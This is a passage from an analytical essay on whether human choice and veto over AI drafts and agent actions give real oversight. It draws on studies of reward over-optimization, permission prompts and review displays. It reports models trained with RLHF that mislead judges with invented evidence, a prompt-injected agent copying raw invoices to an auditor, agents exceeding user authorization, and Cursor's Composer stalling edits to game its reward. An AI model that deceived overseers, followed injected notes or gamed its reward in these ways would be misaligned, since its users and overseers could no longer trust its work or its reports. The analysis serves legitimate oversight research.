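A draft taken at random would be worth $200 on average, however many drafts there were. If she recognized the concession and avoided it, she would send it only when all three drafts contained it, and her pick would be worth $488 on average. The value of choosing among the same three drafts therefore depends on how she reads the concession.

If the reward model shares her taste, an assistant that sent its own top-scoring draft would also average −$232. Her choice then doesn't make the result worse, but it doesn't act as a check either, even though the letter now goes out with a person's approval.

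Random error alone can't produce this reversal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves. If both have a mean of zero, the expected quality of a draft with a given score is

E[X | score] = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If half the variance in scores is noise, each extra point on the score brings, on average, half a point of quality, so the top-scoring draft is still the best bet. It would be a worse bet than an average draft only if the scores contained another kind of error, such as a fault that raises a draft's score.

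### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers call the result over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the predicted reward makes the true reward strictly lower.

Gao and his co-authors measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they didn't have to pay for human judgments at every step. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models, which represented a developer's imperfect copy of human preferences. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

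For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, and measures how far selection has shifted the output. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the copy's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If it peaked with 10 candidates, for example, the gain would disappear at about 740. Picking among three or four drafts from an untrained system would therefore still help, but it can become a problem when training has already moved the drafts past the peak.

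More training comparisons and larger reward models both reduced the problem. The usual penalty for moving away from the original system helped little in this experiment, since it worked like stopping the training early. Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on comparisons follow a similar curve.

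These results favor live choice because the copies had errors that the gold model, which stood in for the human judges, did not share. If a developer has over-optimized an imperfect copy of a designer's taste, some drafts will look bad to the designer, and she can reject them. Shared errors are worse because the human judges make them too.

### Models that became better at convincing people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for that worse case in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know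 whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website, and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Errors in people's judgments | Wrong outputs that people approved |
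|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, readers rejected 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%. They were wrong in 58.5% of their judgments overall, which is worse than tossing a coin.

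The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance here, although it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

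The experiment used small models that are old by now, and its judges were in a hurry. For programs, the researchers also used a substitute for human approval. Students in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched the students' judgments almost as well as the students matched each other. Developers who also reward correctness, as OpenAI says it does, should see less of the effect where they can measure correctness, which they mostly can't do for something like a letter to an unhappy client.

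### Hints people liked and hints that helped

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on what people prefer with training it on how well they decide. In the main experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Most saw a model's hints about what to look for, such as grammatical slips or neatly balanced phrases, but no recommended answer.

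For one set of hints, the researchers collected 18,891 comparisons of which hints people liked better and trained a model on them in the usual way. The training succeeded by its own standard, since people preferred the new hints to untrained ones 62.2% of the time. For another set, the researchers recorded 21,263 judgments by people who had seen various hints and built a model to predict such judgments. They then rewarded hints that this model predicted would lead people to the right answer.

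| Hints shown | Accuracy on all posts | On human-written posts | On AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained on preference | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Trained on decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Whether a hint pointed to the right answer mattered most, but it had almost no effect on which hint people preferred. When two hints about an AI-written post pointed in opposite directions, people preferred the one that pointed to AI only 50.8% of the time. Yet in the first round of judgments, they judged 65.3% of AI-written posts correctly when the hint pointed to AI, and 37.3% when it pointed to a human. They somewhat preferred longer hints, choosing a hint that was more than 50 words longer 58.7% of the time.

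This result is milder than Wen and colleagues' because preference training didn't make people worse judges than they were without hints. It optimized the hints for qualities that hardly affected whether people were right. Only 97 people received preference-trained hints, but the gap of almost ten points between the two kinds of training is too large to be explained by chance.

Training on decisions also relies on a prediction, and the model that makes it can be wrong. The model predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints trained against it, but they were right 63.7% of the time. It didn't overestimate people's accuracy with hints trained in other ways, so the training had probably begun to exploit its mistakes. The method also needs cases with known answers, and nobody can tell the designer's assistant which of last year's letters were the right ones to send.

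### Counting the proposals that look right

Jan Leike, the first author of the paper on reward modeling, suggested in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that developers needn't work out how to make advanced AI safe all at once. They could build a system just capable enough to help find better methods. That plan requires people to recognize good proposals, and much of the online discussion of the post was about whether they can.

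One critic objected that optimizing for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also favors proposals that fool the reviewer. A commenter then illustrated the objection by suggesting that, of all possible 10,000-bit texts (roughly 200 words each), perhaps 2^200 are safety proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct.

On these numbers, only one promising proposal in 2^100 is correct, so isolating the correct ones takes another 100 bits of selection for correctness. More selection for appearance can't provide those bits, because the incorrect proposals look promising too. For a smaller example, suppose 1,024 possible letters would look good to the designer and 64 of them are safe to send. She needs four bits of selection for safety, which she can't get by rereading the letters for tone.

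Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write to look like good safety research is persuasive but wrong, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought the count left out the main consideration, how well the reviewer can evaluate. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he expected good work to become the easier way to pass a long evaluation in which well-informed critics point out holes, though this would depend on the kind of work.

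The critic replied that a human author can see how she arrived at a proposal, so she can trust the process as well as the result. An AI could more easily present reasoning it hadn't used.

Someone else asked whether the 2^200 proposals would survive a week of study by a researcher such as Christiano. The reply included guesses for several lengths of evaluation. The last column of the table is calculated from those guesses, assuming that 2^100 proposals are correct and that the reviewer never rejects a correct one.

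| Evaluation | Proposals that still look promising | Bits of selection still needed |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 2^300 | 200 |
| A day's thought | 2^250 | 150 |
| A month's thought | 2^200 | 100 |
| Five years' thought | 2^150 | 50 |

According to the reply, the original point still stands, since even five years of thought would leave far more wrong proposals than right ones. But by the same guesses, careful review adds a great deal, because a month of thought supplies 100 bits that the quick judgments made during training did not.

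These numbers are invented. More seriously, the count gives the chance of a correct proposal only if the system is equally likely to produce every promising one. Another commenter pointed out that a system trained to imitate existing safety research, without any reward for approval, shouldn't make the problem worse than it already is with human authors. Approval training offers no such assurance, because it favors whichever promising proposals are easiest to produce. How many of those are wrong depends on the subject. Christiano noted that in mathematics, recognizing a good answer is much easier than finding one, and he placed safety research somewhere in the middle. Most short business letters that look fine are fine, so the designer usually needs few extra bits, but a ten-page contract might require many more.

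Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good proposals from ones that only look good. He thought unaided reviewers would probably accept some bad ones, though he wasn't certain this would happen with the first useful systems. He was more hopeful about reviewers with AI help. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay on the same plan, concludes that there is "a real shot" at success but that failure is "unfortunately plausible".

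### What makes a judgment independent

Suppose the training judges miss 10% of damaging concessions, and the designer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the concessions get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get past both, and her review catches nothing the judges missed. She is equally accurate in both cases, so her accuracy alone can't show whether her review adds oversight.

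Choosing different people is the least dependable way to make judges independent of those who trained the proposer. The readers who judged answers for Wen and colleagues weren't the people whose preferences had trained the general reward model, but the trained model's arguments still persuaded them. A lawyer would help the designer more than another designer would, because the lawyer knows what a concession means.

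Giving people more time to choose is more promising. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could find them. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their own readers would have resisted the trained model's arguments with more time. Giving the training judges more time wasn't enough, since the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either.

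Tools that check facts help as long as training hasn't already rewarded proposals for passing the same check. The students could run each program and write their own tests, but training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests like these. The full set, with an average of 34 tests per problem, caught errors that the students missed. For the designer, the equivalent check is to open the contract and look for the delivery date, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on how warmly the letter is written. A second AI system could check for her, but if its developer trained it on the same judges' approval, it may also favor the concession.

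A different standard can also separate her judgment from the training signal. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a separate standard into training. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. They then test the finished system on prompts they had set aside, and accept it only if they can be confident that its average harm score is within a set limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". The separation is only partial because the harm model also learned what counts as harmful from people's comparisons. If those people overlooked a kind of harm, the system can pass the test and still cause it.

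The designer can do something similar by asking what each draft admits or promises before she asks which one she likes. Her answers will stay independent only while the assistant isn't learning from them. If its developer trains it on her rejections, it will stop writing the concessions she catches and may keep writing the ones she misses. Her letters will improve, but she will be less and less likely to notice the faults that remain.

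## The veto over rare bad options

The designer may miss most of the faults that remain in her assistant's letters, but a single catch could still be worth more than years of picking the nicer draft. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains another client's confidential rates, and sending it would cost her $5,000 in lost work. Reading a letter before it goes out takes $0.50 of her time. Rejecting a good letter costs her $1, because she has to write a quick replacement. If she catches a share d of the bad letters and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones, her veto adds on average

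0.001 × 5,000 × d − 0.999 × 1 × f − 0.5 ≈ 5d − f − 0.5

dollars per letter. If she rejects 5% of the good letters and catches 90% of the bad ones, the veto is worth $3.95 per letter. If she catches only 10%, she loses five cents per letter and would do slightly better not to read them. She breaks even at 11%.

At a hundred letters a year, she would meet a bad one about once a decade, so nine years without a useful veto wouldn't show that the veto was worthless. A fault this rare barely changes the average approval score. If she rated every good letter 90 out of 100 and the leak 0, the average would fall from 90 to 89.91. A developer might not see the leak at all, since a trial of 1,000 letters has a 37% chance of containing no leaks.

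### What a veto asks of the person

The designer can veto a draft without judging which one is best, because she only has to recognize that it is unacceptable. She may not know whether an apology or a firm letter will get her paid and still know that the letter must not disclose another client's rates. Her accountant, who has no opinion on tone, could veto a letter that did. Comparisons don't teach a reward model which drafts are unacceptable, so a veto adds a judgment that this kind of training leaves out.

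A veto keeps its value even when training makes the drafts more alike, because its value comes from blocking the rare letter that is far worse than the rest. A perfect veto that blocks one letter in 1,000 conveys only about 0.011 bits per letter, compared with up to two bits for her choice among drafts, yet it would be worth $4.50 per letter after subtracting the cost of reading.

A veto needs a safe fallback. Holding back a letter costs the designer a dollar, but stopping a car in fast traffic may be as dangerous as driving on. The veto's value also depends on what the assistant offers or does after a refusal.

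### Fifty needless vetoes for one good one

If the designer catches 90% of bad letters and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, fewer than 2% of her vetoes are correct. In ten years she would reject about fifty good letters and probably one bad one. Each needless veto requires a rewrite and looks like a mistake, so she will be tempted to reject fewer letters.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad cases from good ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she calls a case bad. Suppose the designer's suspicion follows one bell curve for good letters and another, with a higher average, for bad letters. Her rates of 90% and 5% imply that the two averages are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. The table keeps that distance, her sensitivity, fixed and varies her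 criterion.

| Good letters rejected | Bad letters caught | Vetoes that are correct | Value per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 30% | $1.67 |
| 1% | 73% | 7% | $3.12 |
| 5% | 90% | 1.8% | $3.95 |
| 18% | 98% | 0.5% | $4.21 |

As she grows more reluctant to reject letters, a larger share of her vetoes are correct, but the veto loses value. Under the most valuable criterion, she would reject almost one good letter in five and make more than 180 needless vetoes for each correct one, which few people would keep up for ten years.

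### Whether people notice rare faults

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets in a visual search when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Later studies found the effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

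The effect resembles moving up the table above. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear difference from novices. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

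The effect also appears in real medical work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting in a laboratory, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The rarity of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

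The designer's bad letters are ten times rarer than that. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied targets this rare using data from a phone game in which players search luggage X-rays for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At a 5% false-rejection rate, that drop would cut the value of the designer's veto from $4.05 per letter to $0.80. She might do better, though, because players of a free game risk nothing.

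Telling people after every case whether they were right makes the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift larger, probably because it nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback seemed, if anything, to help in the experiments on people working with AI, but an AI that is often wrong gives people far more errors to learn from.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Mixing in extra cases with known targets helped, as many airports already do by projecting fake weapons into baggage scans. But when people searched for two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind the researchers had planted more often. Planting leaked rates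 among the designer's letters might help her spot leaks but not a conceded breach of contract.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to give too little attention to evidence against it. It can weaken a veto even when faults are common. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from an early version of GPT-4. They told the freelancers the answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and asked them to spend about 20 minutes per question checking online.

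The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Participants' final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, while accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%. They were answering specialist questions without being specialists, so the designer should do better with a fault she can recognize, such as another client's name beside a price.

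People overseeing a coding agent can be just as confident in faulty work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without visible signs of failure. Participants often missed these defects but felt very sure of their judgment, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them. When the program visibly failed, they readily saw that something was wrong. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said they become "mindless" about checking once they know the AI "is doing a good job."

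Some of that relaxation is reasonable. If the designer's assistant improved until only one letter in 10,000 was bad, reading every letter would cost her more than it saved, even if she still caught 90% of the bad ones. With her other figures unchanged, she would break even at about one bad letter in 8,200.

### How people use their veto over coding agents

Users approve 97% of Claude Code permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which gives a rough idea of what such approvals are worth. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless requests, as users do in ordinary work, their veto would add $0.15 per proposal in the designer's example. It would add about $0.32 if they stopped dangerous commands at the rate seen early in a session, and lose $0.28 at the rate seen after fifty or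 more requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, such as the name of a script but not what it would do.

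Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with interruptions. An Anthropic analysis, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, while automatic approval also rose with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interrupting works well when an agent gradually goes wrong, but it can't replace a veto if the agent deletes a database in one step, because the user will be too late.

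The usefulness of a veto also depends on what the approval request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

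Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The last column of the table applies their results to the designer's letters.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Value per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | $1.67 |
| The user's instructions and a full log of events | 67.5% | 12.5% | $2.75 |
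| The same facts, with the overall effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | $3.15 |

The best display raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. Even if that doubled the cost of each review, the veto would still be worth about $2.65, more than with the short description. The difference between the two fuller displays could be due to chance. All these detection rates would probably fall if only one request in 1,000 were unsafe. A clearer display also doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to show an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

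### Aiming the veto

The main reply to these results is that a person doesn't need to review everything and can focus on the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

Suppose a filter holds back 20 of every 1,000 letters for the designer to read, such as those that quote prices from outside the email thread. If these include 95% of the bad letters, she spends $10 per 1,000 letters on reading instead of $500. If she still catches 90% of the bad letters she sees and rejects 5% of the good ones, her veto is worth $4.26 per letter written, up from $3.95. Almost half of her vetoes are now correct, so she has much more reason to stay alert.

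The filter lets some bad letters through without review. If she could keep her detection rate at 90% while reading all thousand letters, the filter would have to send her at least 88% of the bad ones to be worth using. But if reading everything lowered her detection rate to the 27% seen in the phone game, a filter that sent her only 18% of the bad letters would do as well as having her read them all.

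Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without review, and sends riskier actions, such as running shell commands, to the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. At those rates, automatic review of the designer's letters would be worth about $4.15 per letter, before the cost of running it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user knows best what she agreed to, so such cases are good ones for her to review.

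Results from ordinary use are also evidence for targeted review by a machine. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so their tasks may have differed. The comparison also doesn't measure how well people do when they see only the risky cases.

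Other methods also reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code showed users 84% fewer requests when it ran commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do. But a sandbox only helps if someone has set its limits correctly. People can also choose when to review actions closely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

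*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) works out where limited human review helps most. An AI system assessed ten aspects of a research paper, such as its novelty, and the researchers chose which of the ten a human should assess too. In the simplest version of their model, human effort is most useful on aspects that strongly affect the final score and that the AI's assessment leaves uncertain. On around 3,400 conference papers, using 20% to 30% of the human input predicted the reviewers' average scores about as well as using all of it. But the method minimizes ordinary prediction error, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. The designer's filter should also weigh the size of the loss, so that a 1% chance of losing $5,000 ranks above a 50% chance of an awkward sentence.

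A filter that looks at one action at a time would miss the invoice example, because sending a file to an approved auditor looks routine. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 steps that would have broken the user's rules. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

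## Who decides what is on the menu

A veto protects the designer from proposals that are worse for her than saying no. Whether she ends up with anything better depends on what the proposer offers.

### Offering the least she will accept

Suppose the designer advertises on a platform whose AI agent proposes her monthly budget. She spends $100 now, and her ideal is $500. The platform has given the agent the goal of raising her spending to $1,000. On a line marked in hundreds of dollars, the status quo is 1, her ideal is 5 and the proposer's ideal is 10.

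If she cares only about how far the budget is from $500, then $900 is no worse for her than $100, because both are $400 away. So the agent proposes $900, and she accepts. Her veto protects her from a loss but doesn't secure any gain. Almost any figure between $100 and $900 would suit her better, but she can only say yes or no to $900.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyze the power to decide which public spending proposals get a vote. In their model, a single official proposes a budget, knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget they will approve. If they reject the proposal, a fallback set by law applies. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. For example, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive bridge if the old one is in worse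 condition.

Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing their model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916. The model predicts that districts with a low 1916 figure would spend more in the 1970s, other things being equal.

The table shows how the designer's result changes with the rules.

| Rules | Budget she accepts | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
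| One proposal, fallback of $100 | $900 | $400 |
| One proposal, fallback of $300 | $700 | $200 |
| One proposal, fallback of $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Two agents compete to have their own plan chosen | $500 | $0 |
| She can change the figure | $500 | $0 |

Oddly, she ends up closer to her ideal in the second row because she gave up part of her veto. If she lets the agent spend up to $300 without asking, a refusal leaves her at $300, and the agent can't get more than $700. Romer and Rosenthal similarly find that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without their approval. They assume the official doesn't control the fallback, but a software company often controls what happens after a user refuses. If the platform removed its $100 plan, the agent could get $1,000.

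Competition helps if each agent earns something only when she picks its plan. One offers $800 to beat an offer of $900, the other offers $700, and so on down to $500. But two agents that both aim to raise her total spending have no reason to undercut each other, so she could still face two offers of $900. Asking several AI models for proposals may also help less than it seems, because their answers are often similar.

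The right to amend is simpler, since she can type in $500 herself. But she has to know what she wants, and she may need the agent to raise the subject. An agent with the goal of getting her to spend $200 would leave the budget at $100 rather than start a discussion that ends at $500.

The agent can get her to accept $900 only because it can predict the most she will accept. Suppose it could predict only that her ideal is between $400 and $600, with every figure equally likely. The most she would accept is then between $700 and $1,100, so $900 has only a 50% chance of passing. The agent does best by proposing $700, which she is sure to accept. That leaves her $200 closer to her ideal than $900 would. If a proposer has aims of its own, accurate prediction of her choices (premise 1) can therefore make her veto less valuable to her.

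A system trained purely on how much she likes each budget would propose $500. But if the developer records only whether she accepts, $500 and $900 earn the same reward. The system's choice between them can then depend on anything else the developer rewards, such as revenue.

### Options that never reach the menu

In the earlier example, the designer knew she had promised next week to an old client. That knowledge was worth an average of $26 per email because she could switch to a letter offering a later start. If all three drafts instead accept the new job for Monday, she can still refuse them, but if she has no time to write her own letter, the new client goes elsewhere. She avoids losing $2,000 but doesn't earn the $600 that the later start would have brought, so the average value of her knowledge falls to $20 per email. Her knowledge would be worth nothing if she also had to pick one of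 the three drafts.

Filtering by predicted approval can produce such a menu. If accepting is right for 99 designers in 100, three versions of the acceptance letter may outscore every letter that offers a later start. An assistant that keeps only the top three of sixteen drafts would then discard the later-start letter she needed, and she couldn't tell from the menu that it had been written.

*The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis on training systems whose outputs go through selection, argues that selection can fail only if the pool contains nothing worth choosing or the judge scores the candidates wrongly where it matters. The designer can correct the assistant's ranking of the three drafts on her menu, but not its errors in ranking the other thirteen, which she doesn't see. If her preferred draft were equally likely to hold any of the sixteen places, she would see it only 19% of the time.

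She would lose much less if the assistant added a line saying it had also considered a letter offering a later start. She could then ask for that letter, even if it scored too low to be on the menu.

### Ruling out some good proposals in advance

The designer can also influence the menu by deciding in advance which proposals she will allow. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) study a principal who lets an agent propose a project but first sets rules about which projects are permitted. The principal can check the proposed project but can't see which others were available.

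*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by their work, gives a small example. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal. Project B is available 70% of the time and is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. The agent and principal can carry out only one project, and if they don't agree, both get nothing.

A principal who judges each proposal on its merits will accept A, because 10 is better than nothing, so the agent always proposes A. If the principal rules out A in advance, the agent proposes B whenever it can, and the principal averages 70. Accepting A at random 77% of the time would raise that average to 72.3. The agent would still prefer to propose B, since a 77% chance of 9 is worth only 6.93 to the agent.

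The designer's assistant may have no interests of its own, but if it always shows her the draft with the highest predicted approval, it behaves like this agent. Suppose an apology is always possible, scores 9 and is worth $10 to her, while a letter that sets out the facts is possible 70% of the time, scores 7 and is worth $100. If she judges each letter on its own, she accepts an apology every time. A standing rule against apologies raises her average from $10 to $70 if the assistant applies it before choosing what to show her. She has to keep to the rule even when only an apology is available and she would be better off accepting it.

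She would do even better if she could see both letters instead of relying on the rule. She would average $73, because she could take the factual letter when there was one and the apology when there wasn't.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit him. He loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and doing so may lead the agent to propose a much better one. The rule should usually become stricter as the agent gets more projects to choose from. This favors stricter rules for an AI system that can write hundreds of drafts and show only one.

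A strict rule can also block the only good option. Armstrong and Vickers discuss a competition authority that wants to maximize the total benefit to companies and consumers. If it blocks every merger that harms consumers, a company may propose a merger that is less profitable but better overall. But if the company has only one possible merger, the authority may block it even though it would have increased the total benefit.

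### How a proposer responds to expected refusals

The advertising agent would set the designer's budget at $1,000 if she had no veto, but because she has one, it proposes $900. Premise 6 is therefore false in this example, since the possibility of a refusal changes the proposal. The designer never refuses, so her approval rate is 100%. If the platform concluded that her approval was a formality and removed it, her budget would rise to $1,000.

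The agent could also make refusal less likely without changing the budget, for example by describing $1,000 a month as "$33 a day" and leaving out the monthly total. The prospect of refusal improves proposals only if the person refuses what is actually bad for her. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to win more approval for wrong answers, an extreme case of becoming more acceptable without improving.

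A model can also respond by proposing less. Cursor's model Composer did this by asking questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. According to Jackson and colleagues, nothing reversed this incentive, so editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. A user who saw only one conversation could easily have mistaken this behavior for caution.

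### A coding tool that learns from each refusal

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson and colleagues explain how the model learns from these choices with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

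0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it could lead to others.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. If people had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The main benefit is having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, about 49 instead of 70. That helps programmers concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted suggestions got better.

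Cursor also measures what happens after Composer proposes an edit. In a comparison between versions, edits from the new version stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but they are better evidence of quality than acceptance, because a programmer may accept an edit and then delete it when it fails.

The 25% threshold also hides some suggestions that people would have wanted. One programmer in five would accept a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance, but under the simplified reward the model should not show it to anyone. If the suggestion fixed a serious bug, showing it could be worth distracting the other four. Hiding suggestions also makes the model's mistakes harder to correct. If the model underestimates how often programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion and stops showing it, there are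 no acceptances to correct the estimate. The training method includes some randomness, so a few such suggestions may still appear.

The recorded choices can also be poor evidence of what people want. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to consider a good suggestion would train the model not to make it.

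When a developer trains on people's choices, later choices become easier to predict. Suppose the designer's departures from her assistant's top draft add $10 per letter in the first year, and each year's training captures half of the remaining value. By the sixth year, they add only $0.31 per letter, less than the $0.50 it costs her to read one. The redundancy argument would then hold for most of her letters, but only because the assistant had been trained on her earlier choices. The assistant's drafts now include the value that her departures used to add. The decline affects only what the assistant can learn from her past choices, so her knowledge of a promise she made yesterday is worth as much as it would have been in the first year.

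The same learning can harm her if the agent's aims differ from hers. Each time she accepts or refuses an advertising budget, the agent learns more about her limit, until it can propose $900 instead of $700 with little risk that she refuses. She could protect herself by refusing everything above $600, but she would then turn down some budgets that are better for her than the fallback.

### The Habermas Machine

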